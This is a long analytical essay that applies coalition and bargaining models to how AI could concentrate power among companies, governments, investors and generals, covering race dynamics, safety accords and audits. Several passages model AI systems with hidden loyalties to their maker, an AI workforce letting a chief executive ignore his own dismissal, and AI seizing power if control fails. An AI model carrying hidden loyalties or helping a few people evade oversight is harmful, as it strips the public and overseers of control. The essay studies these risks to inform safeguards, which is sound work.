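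Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, later testified that the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). She complained that Altman told different people opposite things, yet she had wanted him to stay. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had been "very worried that the employees were going to leave en masse" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*). Altman had his job back within a week of his dismissal (Hetzner, 2023).

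Investors were also trying to bring Altman back, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, so we can't tell how much the staff letter achieved by itself.

Automation would have weakened the staff's threat to leave. Suppose the directors thought OpenAI was worth 100 with its staff and 20 without them. A mass departure would have reduced that value by 80. If AI systems could have done three quarters of the staff's work, the reduction would have been only 20, and the directors might have refused the staff's demands. Microsoft would also have had less reason to hire 770 people whose work its own systems could do.

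The board wouldn't necessarily have been safer, though. The staff used their leverage to restore a chief executive, but they might use it another time to restrain one. A chief executive whose AI workforce obeyed him personally could ignore staff objections, and perhaps even his own dismissal. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want AI companies to have strong, independent boards and employees to keep some influence over AI development even after AI could replace them.

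### When partners need one another less

Members of a coalition are safer when their partners would lose something by removing them. Suppose three members equally split a country's income of 60 units a year. Each has a 50 per cent chance of successfully betraying the other two, and gets nothing if the attempt fails. If nobody else could do the partners' work, and removing them would permanently halve the country's income, a betrayer could expect an average of 15 units a year, which is less than the 20 from an equal split. If AI systems could do most of that work, so that income fell by only a tenth, the average would rise to 27. Each member would then need at least 27 units a year to stay loyal, or 81 in total, which is more than the 60 available.

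So the automation that lets the three do without everyone else can also break up the group, even if AI makes all of them stronger.

In the model of coalitions without binding promises, the investor, the company and the general have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and all three stay in the coalition. If AI doubles everyone's power, nothing changes, because only each member's share of the total matters. But if only the general's power grows and it rises above 7, his partners' combined power, he can remove them both and rule alone.

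A moderate difference in growth is enough. Suppose the general automates his forces quickly and his power grows by 20 per cent a year, while the others' grows by 10 per cent.

| Years of growth | General | Investor and company together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 10.2 |

He overtakes them in the fourth year. If his power grew by 12 per cent instead, he would need almost 19 years. If the company's power grew at 20 per cent instead of his, it would overtake the other two in the eighth year, because it starts with 4 against their combined 8.

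The investor and the company can foresee this, and for more than three years they have enough power together to remove the general. But the company can't do it alone, and the investor gains nothing by helping because the company would then remove the investor.

The investor's choice may change near the end if a year passes between one removal and the next. Suppose the three divide the 60 units in proportion to their power, so that the investor gets 15 units in the first year, falling to about 13 in the fourth. With a δ of 0.9, these four payments are worth about 49. Joining a removal at the start would bring in about 26 for one year and then nothing, so the investor has no reason to do it. In the fourth year, however, the investor chooses between 13 units and 26, with nothing to follow in either case. The investor then has reason to help the company, which ends up ruling alone. A general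 who foresees this would do better to slow down, or give his partners some of his new strength, than to fall just short of being safe.

### Whether a lead would last

Researchers disagree about what happens after one member or one AI project gets ahead. Forethought expects the lead to grow, because training the best systems is getting more expensive, which leaves fewer competitors, and because the first project to automate AI research may pull far ahead. Stix and colleagues also expect a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the companies furthest ahead are most able to extend their lead.

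Sceptics answer that a project can't get far by itself, because it needs chips, energy, factories and other people's inventions, and has to pay for them. A project that keeps its own inventions to itself gives up the money it could have made by licensing them, while its rivals trade with one another and reinvest the profits. On this view, a broad coalition would match the leader and would look much like the ordinary world economy. A company rich enough to outspend everyone else combined would already be a large part of that economy.

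Those who expect a lasting lead reply that investors or a government could support a secretive project for years, which may be long enough. A broad coalition would also struggle to keep its discoveries from the leader, since any of its many members might leak or sell them. Such coalitions are also hard to form. Together, the second to tenth most powerful countries could probably defeat the most powerful one, but they seldom try. Each would have to worry, as an investor would, about what its partners might do after winning.

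Much of this dispute is about how quickly knowledge and money spread. Suppose a project has a tenth of the world's productive capacity, and its capacity grows by 50 per cent a year. If everyone else's grows by 10 per cent, the project overtakes the rest of the world combined in just over seven years. If its inventions spread and everyone else's capacity grows by 30 per cent, it needs more than fifteen years, and has to keep growing faster than the others throughout.

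According to Forethought, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever had the best score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, as of April 2025. This supports both sides, because very few companies could compete for the lead but none had kept it permanently.

### Using AI to enforce agreements

AI could also help members trust one another by tracking payments, troop movements and the use of computing power, much as cartels exchange sales figures. Better information would prevent the damaging fights that Green and Porter described. But if a successful betrayal is final, the warning has to come before it happens. Suppose monitoring stops three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. A member's chance of success then falls from 40 per cent to 10, and a tenth of the income is enough to keep that member loyal. If the general runs the monitoring himself, however, it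 reduces only his partners' chances.

Monitoring doesn't make anyone keep a promise. OpenAI's founders had trouble with a promise long before the dispute with the board. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports Altman's testimony in May 2026, in a lawsuit Musk had brought against the company. Altman said that Musk had at first wanted total control of any for-profit OpenAI company and had promised to reduce it over time. Altman doubted Musk would do so, since in his experience leaders rarely give up power over a successful company. When the other founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk said he might pass it on to his children. Altman was defending himself in court, so his account is not neutral, but it describes a clear commitment problem.

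A jointly controlled AI system might solve it. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that the world's main powers could set up an institution run by AI, agree on its goals and give it enough force to defend itself. It could store exact copies of its instructions and check later versions of itself against them. They thought such an institution might pursue the same goals for millions of years.

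Members of a ruling group could use a smaller version of this to enforce agreements among themselves, since they have no court to do so. In an earlier example, the general attacked the company because it was about to become stronger than him. Fighting would give him an average of 37.8 units a year and the company 16.2. A system that both trusted could guarantee him 40 and the company 20, however strong the company became, leaving both better off. This split is close to each side's chance of winning a fight today, which is roughly where Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* predicts such bargains will settle. The paper also acknowledges that they inevitably favour the powerful.

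The coalition's stability would depend largely on who could change the system's instructions. If any two of the three members could do it, they could cut the third out of the agreement, and the endless bidding over who gets what would start again. If a change required all three, each would have a veto, and any agreed division would be stable. The coalition would also have to hold together until the system was ready. The company would probably build it, so the other two would need to be sure that the system had no hidden loyalty to the company.

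They might not know enough to write a good agreement, either. GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* describes how the prospect of radical change from AI gives people a reason to make agreements in advance, but also makes it hard to know what those agreements should cover.

A perfectly enforced agreement within the group could be worse for people outside it than constant quarrelling, because members who no longer fear one another have less reason to look for allies among the public.

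### Abundance and bargains

A much larger income doesn't necessarily make members content with their shares, even if each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. Suppose three members split the income equally, and the value of income to each rises with its square root. A hundredfold increase then makes a third of the income ten times as valuable, but it also makes the whole income ten times as valuable, so each member is as tempted as before to take everything.

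Abundance helps hold a group together when there is a limit to how much each member can benefit from money. Suppose an income of x units is worth x/(x + 20) to a member, which approaches 1 as x grows but never reaches it. If three members divide 60 units equally, each share is worth 0.5, while the whole income would be worth 0.75 to one member. A member who would get nothing after a failed betrayal therefore stays loyal unless the chance of success is above two thirds. With 6,000 units, that chance would have to be above 99 per cent. Abundance does not make a member more loyal if they want to be the only ruler or could always use more resources.

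Abundance might also help people with different aims make deals. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill think humanity is most likely to reach a very good future through partial agreement about what is good, together with trade or compromise. If one member wants to explore space and another wants to preserve nature on Earth, each can get most of what they want.

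But the number of people in the bargain matters. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers things that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Suppose everyone values a unit spent on this, whoever spends it, a tenth as much as a unit spent on themselves. If three rulers agree to give one unit each, each gets back only 0.3 units' worth, so the deal isn't worth making. If 20 people make the same agreement, each gets back 2 units' worth. Even a perfectly stable bargain among three rulers would therefore leave out many of the deals that a larger group could make. Partly for this reason, Forethought tentatively favours spreading power fairly widely and making it easier for people to coordinate.

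### Suppliers, access and audits

Davidson and his co-authors recommend several remedies that would make betrayal less likely to succeed, such as having armed forces buy AI from more than one independent project. Davidson told Filan that he knew of no weapons manufacturer that had used its own products to stage a coup. He thought this was partly because manufacturers need soldiers to operate the weapons and because several suppliers would have to collude. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI project could remove the need to collude.

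Having several suppliers lowers the risk of a coup only if their systems can stop one another. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 30 per cent chance of being willing to join a coup. If a coup needs all three, the chance that all are willing is under 3 per cent. But Davidson also thinks that a tenth of the forces might be enough if the rest did nothing in a crisis. If one supplier could succeed alone, the chance that at least one of the three is willing would be about 66 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a single supplier. The suppliers also have to be independent. If three manufacturers all design their weapons with the same project's AI, the weapons could all have the same hidden loyalty.

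A related remedy is to prevent any single person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could go through lower-ranking officers, or require several people's approval. Either measure would make a coup depend on backers again, as it did before automation.

Sharing access to the best AI would keep the members' power closer together. If the general's partners had the same technology and all three grew by 20 per cent a year, he would never overtake them. However, some AI capabilities are dangerous in themselves, and the more people have them, the more likely a terrorist or hostile state is to get them. Forethought therefore recommends sharing strategic advice widely but restricting military research to a few government bodies that oversee one another.

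Audits for hidden loyalties can prevent a fight that nobody wants. Suppose the general gets 20 units a year and is about to replace his troops with the company's robots. He thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the robots secretly obey the company, which would use them next year to leave him with nothing. With a δ of 0.9, replacing his troops is worth 155 to him. If a coup with his present troops has a 30 per cent chance of winning him everything, and he loses little by attempting it, the coup is worth 180, so he attempts it before the robots arrive. If an audit had assured him that the robots had no hidden loyalty to the company, replacing his troops would have been worth 200 and he would have stayed loyal.

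Suppose an independent auditor who would detect a hidden loyalty four times in five, if there were one, finds none. The chance that the robots have one falls to about 6 per cent, going ahead is worth about 189, and so the general doesn't attack. An honest company therefore gains from an audit too. But the auditors need AI good enough to find what the company's AI could hide. If one project is far ahead, the auditors may not have such AI, and the project's own systems can't reliably check themselves.

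### Agreeing to limits in time

A leader who wants more power may try to cancel these safeguards. Forethought expects some of them to survive because other powerful people benefit from them, and a government can't change the terms on which a company supplies its AI without the company's consent. Companies may accept some limits in return for benefits. For example, Stix and colleagues suggest that a company could share information about its internal AI systems with the government in exchange for energy and better security.

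Powerful people also have a reason to support limits before they know who would benefit without them. Suppose the three members are equally likely to end up ruling alone. If each values a share of the income at its square root, a certain third is worth 0.58 and a one-in-three chance of everything is worth 0.33, so all three should accept limits that keep them equal. A member whose chance of ruling alone rises above 58 per cent will refuse.

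Limits can even provoke a betrayal if they come too late. Suppose the general gets 20 units a year and has a 50 per cent chance of success in a coup that would cost him 120 units. Loyalty is worth 200 to him and a coup is worth 180, so he stays loyal. His partners then announce that audits and shared control of the army will begin next year. Once these have reduced his chance of success to 20 per cent, the others can safely cut his income to 12. Staying loyal is now worth only 128, so he has reason to attempt the coup before the limits begin.

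His partners could prevent this by guaranteeing him at least 18 units a year, which would make loyalty worth 182. But he would have to believe they would keep paying after he lost the power to force them to.

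## AI companies, governments and investors as possible coalition partners

The general's partners wanted to limit him before he grew too strong. By late 2026, real AI companies were discussing limits on themselves, and the American and Chinese governments had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

AI companies, governments and investors can cooperate for very different purposes. Three companies could agree to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, which would reduce a danger to everyone. They could also use the same meetings to fix prices, which would make them a cartel, or help a president ignore an election result, which would be taking political power. Any of these agreements is easier to keep when it has few members, none of them is growing much faster than the rest, they need one another, and they can quickly spot cheating and retaliate against it.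 These conditions help us judge whether an agreement will last, but not what it is for.

A public agreement to slow down or share safety information is not evidence of a plan to seize power. The companies and governments are still far from being able to rule together. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

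### Who depends on whom

The largest AI companies buy from one another and own parts of one another. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI and that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A month later, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. At the same time, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion. These dollar figures are commitments or upper limits, not money already paid.

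Such ties make betrayal less attractive but don't rule it out. If Microsoft took business worth 100 from OpenAI, its 27 per cent stake would lose 27 in value. Microsoft would still gain 73, but it would also risk losing a very large customer.

Governments are small customers by comparison. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense (now called the Department of War) offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft is 150 times that maximum. But the government also decides what companies may build and sell. Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* describes orders that speed up permits for data centres and require language models sold to federal agencies to be "ideologically neutral".

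Governments and the AI companies that supply them can also want different things and come into conflict, as in the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. Stead and Hobbs treat that dispute as an early warning of how AI could concentrate power.

### Why companies might race when they would rather not

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

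Suppose everyone knows that the best team is 0.3 ahead of the next in skill, and each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The second team then takes no care, because care would make it slower. The leader can take almost 0.3 units of care, on a scale from 0 to 1, and still win, which leaves about a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

With more teams, the gap between the best two is usually smaller, so the winner cannot be as careful and still win. The table gives the chance of disaster if skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

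| Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill, even their own | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

When two teams know nothing about anyone's skill, each sets its level of care at 0.5. If one team lowered its level to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to about 51 per cent, so its chance of winning safely would hardly change. Knowing the skills makes things worse on average because teams with similar skills find that out.

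The teams' hostility matters too. If two teams thought a rival's safe victory was only half as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster with full information would fall from 67 to 42 per cent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to include companies' promises to give away part of any enormous profits. This could reduce what a company loses when a rival wins, if companies believed each other's promises.

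The teams in this model choose once, but real companies can react to one another, and people seem to take more risks when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind in a repeated game were more inclined to make unsafe choices. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

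Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how much faster three companies would go if they competed than if they followed a common rule. In his example, a month's delay reduces the value of a company's future by 0.25 per cent. Under a common rule, the companies should accept the delay if it reduces the total danger, measured as the sum of the monthly risks, by at least that much. A company acting alone counts only a third of the danger, so it needs a reduction of 0.75 per cent. Its fear of losing its place to a rival raises the figure to 8.3 per cent.

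The three companies each spend half their computing capacity on making AI more capable. That share would be 11 per cent with two companies and 95 per cent with four. The three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Gan took the 18 months and an associated 75 per cent risk of catastrophe from another group's scenario, so his figures illustrate the incentives and don't predict the risk.

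### Amodei's call to pace development

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and try to explain the difficulty.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. ANI reported that Anthropic had committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

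These leaders endorsed an aim, but nobody promised to keep to a particular speed. If companies did make that promise, one of them could secretly train a better model and take its rivals' customers. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two companies would resist the temptation to do this.

Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a company's own profits by 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, but safety research can keep up only if both companies work at half speed. Each company's profits grow by about 5 per cent a year if both work at half speed and 10 per cent if both race at full speed. If racing carries a risk of disaster below 5 per cent a year, both will race, because the extra growth is worth more to them than avoiding the risk. A company that races alone gains about 10 percentage points of extra growth, so if the risk is above 10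 per cent a year, neither company would race even if it could do so undetected.

Between those limits, each company is deterred from cheating by the threat that the other will start racing too, so the agreement depends on how long cheating can stay hidden. If the companies discount future profits at 15 per cent a year and the risk is 5.5 per cent, each will keep its promise only if the other would discover cheating within about a year. At a risk of 7 per cent, the agreement would hold even if discovery took almost five years.

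Outside evaluators could do a lot to make an agreement to limit the speed of AI development workable, because they can see a model before its release. Armstrong and his colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but in their model teams learn how close their rivals are and can't respond to cheating. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can use information about cheating to punish it. It would probably be safest to tell rivals only whether a company is keeping to the limit, not how good its models are.

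Even good information may not be enough to stop a race if companies distrust one another. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company can't be sure that its rival would ever stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, faster detection can do harm at first, because each company loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before it stops too.

A company that slows down alone also reduces the risk much less than if all companies slowed down together. In Gan's example, its rivals cut the share of computing they spend on more capable AI from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. If every company follows the same rule, the risk falls to 6 per cent.

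Companies could also benefit financially from slowing down together, since each would spend less on the race without falling behind. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports the suspicion that this is the real motive behind calls for pacing. Other critics say that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies. These suspicions don't show that the danger is invented, because a company can want both to reduce a danger and to save money.

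An agreement's terms are a better guide than its members' motives to whether it is a safety measure or a cartel. A limit on dangerous research is easier to justify as a safety measure if it leaves prices alone and lets outsiders check compliance, whereas a private agreement on prices or on how much to sell would look like a cartel. Gan draws a similar line, though he doesn't claim that exempting safety agreements from competition law would be harmless. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety, according to The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*.

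### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed that each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent committee of its board responsible for fixing problems.

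The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. A company that ignored it could save money and staff time, and might release a model sooner. The accord sets no limit on speed, so a company could develop AI faster without breaking it.

Employees and board members would probably notice first, then the auditor, if the company gave it enough access. Rivals and the public might never find out, because the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method, so one company's passing result may mean less than another's.

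*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) suggests why discovery matters. In its model, companies divide the market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe company gets nothing if it is found out. A company that becomes twice as fast as its one careful rival by skipping safety work can win two thirds of the market instead of half. Leaving aside the cost of the safety work and any prize for finishing first, cutting safety increases the company's expected share only if the chance of discovery is below 25 per cent. Private audits make discovery by customers less likely.

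At a meeting with the White House on 3 December, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also promised minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to have the board committees meet by then. Outsiders can check whether a company hired an auditor on time much more easily than whether the auditor saw everything it needed to.

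The accord could still reduce danger. A company may find a serious fault that it would otherwise have missed, and its board may prefer to delay a release rather than explain why it ignored a warning. But in Gan's example, if every company raises the share of its computing used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the companies also race faster, so the risk of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. With a common limit on speed as well, the risk would be 4 per cent.

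The government may add firmer measures later. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force is to report within 120 days. That would be early February 2027, just after the companies' deadline for minimum standards.

### The alert channel between the United States and China

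Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in September to talk about advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his warning that their interests would not always coincide. Trump and Xi were to take the talks further in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November.

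Either government could break this agreement by not reporting an incident. An honest report may embarrass it and reveal how advanced its systems are. Suppose a government loses 2 units of payoff by reporting an incident and 10 if it is caught hiding one. It then does better to stay silent if the chance of being caught is below 20 per cent.

That chance is high if an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers, because the hospital may well notice. It is much lower if the agent does something alarming inside an American laboratory. The channel is therefore likely to work better for incidents that cross the border than for early warnings from inside companies.

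Governments themselves also need to hear about incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that both countries would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, then a common threshold for telling each other. In the United States, the new task force was working on reporting procedures, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

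The channel doesn't slow either country down. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That makes a limit on speed unattractive to both, since the United States would risk its lead and China would give up a chance to overtake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing also encourages secrecy, which would make a limit harder to check.

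The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worries that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, somebody might steal it (interview summarised by Zvi, 2026, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). A company can't safely slow down if its rival can take its work, so better security may have to come before any serious agreement.

### With a government or without one

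Companies can run a cartel without a government's help, but ruling a country without that help would be harder because they have no police force or army. A government that has both can fine them, break them up or seize their data centres.

A head of government already has legal authority and command of the armed forces, but may need a company to supply the AI. Their alliance could be stable even if it were very unequal. Suppose that betrayal is final and causes little loss, that a president has an 80 per cent chance of taking over the company, and that the company has a 10 per cent chance of turning its AI against him. By the earlier rule, the president needs at least 80 per cent of the gains and the company at least 10 per cent, so a division is possible. If secret loyalties in the company's systems raised the company's chance to 30 per cent, the two would need 110 per cent in total, so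 no division would satisfy both.

The company's position may also weaken over time, because a president needs it much less once the government can run and improve the systems itself. Its managers might see this coming and demand a permanent say in how the government uses the technology, which brings back the commitment problem.

A company could try to do without a government if its AI gave it enough economic or military power. Altman reportedly described this to OpenAI's staff as one of three possible endgames, in which one developer uses self-improving AI to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals depend on. The News International, citing The Information, says he called that outcome terrible and preferred an international regulator. He also told staff that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind its competitors.

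The remaining endgame was a joint international project, which would channel the main laboratories' research through one body. This might end the race between them, since none of them could get ahead. It would also leave fewer independent organisations able to stop one another, so it would be safer only if many countries shared control.

Power could become concentrated without any plan to seize it. Rose Hadshar of Forethought described one such future to 80,000 Hours. Elections continue, and voters, who have become rich, choose whichever candidate offers them the most. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe, and they may never need to make an explicit agreement.

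### Forethought's estimate

According to Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, small groups of people in AI companies, governments or both might permanently entrench their power. The institute's *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published on 26 November 2026, estimated about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people would end up in control, assuming that somebody builds superintelligence this century and gets it to do what its developers intend. Most of that risk involved heads of government.

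The author made the estimate by judging how likely different routes to control were, and acknowledged that the inputs were gut estimates. Small differences in such guesses can change the result substantially. If a route requires three steps, and each has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier steps have happened, the route has a 12.5 per cent chance. At 40 per cent per step, the route's chance is about 6 per cent, and at 60 per cent it is about 22 per cent.

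The 23 per cent estimate also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that the control problem is solved. Someone who gives the first a 60 per cent chance, and the second a 50 per cent chance if the first happens, would put the overall chance of this outcome with obedient AI at about 7 per cent. If developers failed to control the AI, a few people might still gain power for a while, or the AI might take it from everyone.

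The large role of heads of government is easier to defend than the figure itself, because they can compel companies to cooperate, while a company would usually need to win over or overpower a government. This is a reason to check what governments can do with AI as carefully as what companies can do, including when the two cooperate on safety.

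## What these models cannot tell us about AI and power

Coalition theory can't replace the guesses behind Forethought's 23 per cent estimate. It can show that a coalition would fall apart under certain assumptions, but usually many coalitions would not, and the theory rarely predicts which of those will form.

### More than one stable outcome

In an earlier example, three members each had a 30 per cent chance of a successful betrayal, so each needed at least 18 of the 60 units to stay loyal. That rules out a split of 30, 20 and 10, but it allows 20 each, or 24, 18 and 18, and countless splits in between. If the members could punish a betrayal later, as in a cartel, even more splits would be possible under the folk theorem.

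Thomas Schelling thought that people often solve this kind of problem by looking for an answer that stands out, which he called a focal point. According to a research summary by the American Economic Association, people who were asked where they would meet someone in New York without arranging it beforehand chose the clock in Grand Central Station at noon.

When the company, the general and the investor first bargain over the 60 units, two divisions stand out as focal points. They could take 20 each, or divide the income in proportion to their powers of 3, 4 and 5, which gives the investor 15, the company 20 and the general 25. The company gets 20 either way, but the investor will argue for the equal division and the general for the proportional one, so focal points narrow the choice without settling it.

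Ideas about justice can affect even selfish people in this way. Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, analyses a game between rival claimants. Suppose the general and the company both want to run the central bank, which is worth 10 units. If only one claims it, that one gets all 10 units. If both claim it, they quarrel and each loses 2 units, and if neither does, neither gains. In one equilibrium the general claims the bank and the company gives way, and in another the company claims it and the general gives way. If nothing favours either of them, there is also an equilibrium in which each claims it with probability 5/6. They then quarrel about 69 per cent of the time and gain nothing on average. If they shared a belief that a civilian should run the bank, the company would claim it and the general would give way. Myerson thinks political institutions have a similar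 foundation, in that people follow a constitution largely because they expect others to follow it.

This kind of expectation matters only if there is more than one equilibrium. If there is just one, rational players have to end up in it, as Myerson points out in *Focal coordination and language in human evolution*. A televised speech might decide which of two generals the army obeys, but it can't make two robbers stay silent in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

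Experiments also show that payoffs alone don't determine the result. In the coordination games discussed in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, players almost always settled on an equilibrium. Which one they reached depended on details such as the number of players and who played with whom, even though their first choices were similar.

The best way to deal with the problem of many equilibria is therefore to study the people as well as the payoffs. Someone who knows a country's precedents, ranks and religious loyalties may recognise which agreement its leaders will find natural, known as a focal point. But the American Economic Association notes that researchers rarely studied focal points, partly because they seemed more like a sociological mystery than something economists could analyse. There are also few precedents for dividing control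 of a powerful AI system, so its owners may have no obvious agreement to settle on.

### Adding up different kinds of power

The model of coalitions without binding promises needs one number for each member's power. Nobody knows how to combine computing capacity, armed force, money and legitimacy into such a number. Suppose the three members hold the following shares of their combined resources.

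| | Computing | Armed force | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 20% | 0% | 65% |
| Company | 70% | 10% | 25% |
| General | 10% | 90% | 10% |

To add up each member's shares, we first have to decide how much each resource counts. The next table shows each member's share of total power under three such choices, and who remains if more than half the power is enough to remove the others.

| How much each resource counts | Investor | Company | General | Who remains |
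|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 28% | 35% | 37% | All three |
| Force 60%, the others 20% each | 17% | 25% | 58% | General |
| Computing 70%, the others 15% each | 24% | 54% | 22% | Company |

All three predictions use the same facts about who owns what. All three members stay if force counts for 49 per cent of power and the other two resources count equally, but the general rules alone if force counts for 51 per cent. A ruler's legitimacy is even harder to include, because it depends on what other people believe and may disappear in a day.

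Even if we knew how to compare these resources, a small error could reverse the prediction. In an earlier example, the members with powers of 4, 7 and 10 removed a fourth member with a power of 2. Now suppose we have underestimated the strongest member's power.

| Strongest member's true power | Who remains |
|---|---|
| 10.9 | The members with 4, 7 and 10.9 |
| 11.1 | All four |
| 12.9 | All four |
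| 13.1 | The strongest alone |

When the strongest member's power is below 11, the members with 4 and 7 can keep him in check by themselves. Above 11 they need the weakest member's help, so they no longer agree to remove that member. Above 13, all three together can't stop him. An analyst who put the strongest member's power at 10.9 when it was 11.1 would be wrong by less than 2 per cent, but would predict the removal of the weakest member, who is safe.

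One way to deal with this is to try every plausible number and keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them. For example, when the investor has 3 and the company has 4, the general's power can be anywhere between 1 and 7 without changing the prediction that all three stay, apart from exact ties. We would only need to know that nobody is stronger than the other two together. In the four-member example, we would need to know the members' power more precisely than anyone does.

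### Fairness, pride and revenge

Most of the calculations so far measure payoffs in income. But people also care about ideology, status and revenge, and they will sometimes give up money rather than accept an insulting deal.

Economists study this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* reports that almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30 per cent.

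People might be less likely to refuse low offers out of pride if more money were at stake. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues tested this in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011) by running the game in eight villages in Meghalaya, in north-east India. The sums ranged from 20 rupees, the pay for less than two hours' work, to 20,000 rupees, the pay for 1,600 hours. People seldom make very low offers, so the researchers worded the instructions to encourage such offers.

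As the sums grew, players offered a smaller percentage but more rupees. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games* (2015), a summary of the experiment, reports that only one player in 24 rejected the offer at the highest stake, about a year's income. More than a quarter did at the next highest, about a month's income.

So pride mattered much less when a year's income was at stake, but a month's income was not enough to make everyone accept. The result for the highest stake also comes from few people. Even if 18 per cent of villagers would reject such offers, a group of 24 would produce at most one rejection about one time in twenty.

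Other experiments found effects in the same direction. In *High Stakes and Acceptance Behavior in Ultimatum Bargaining*, people accepted a smaller share when the sum was 50 times as large. In *Money talks*, players rejected 56 per cent of unfair offers at low stakes and 38 per cent at high stakes. They also rejected 34 per cent of all offers from people but 18 per cent of those from computers. The experiment doesn't settle whether people would reject as few offers from a machine acting on a general's behalf.

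Villagers and students may also be a poor guide to how rulers behave. LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014), in *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, recruited 102 Americans with senior experience in government, business and policy organisations, including former members of Congress. The recruits played for a lottery prize of $100. On average, they offered $43 and would accept no less than $31, compared with $39 and $25 for students.

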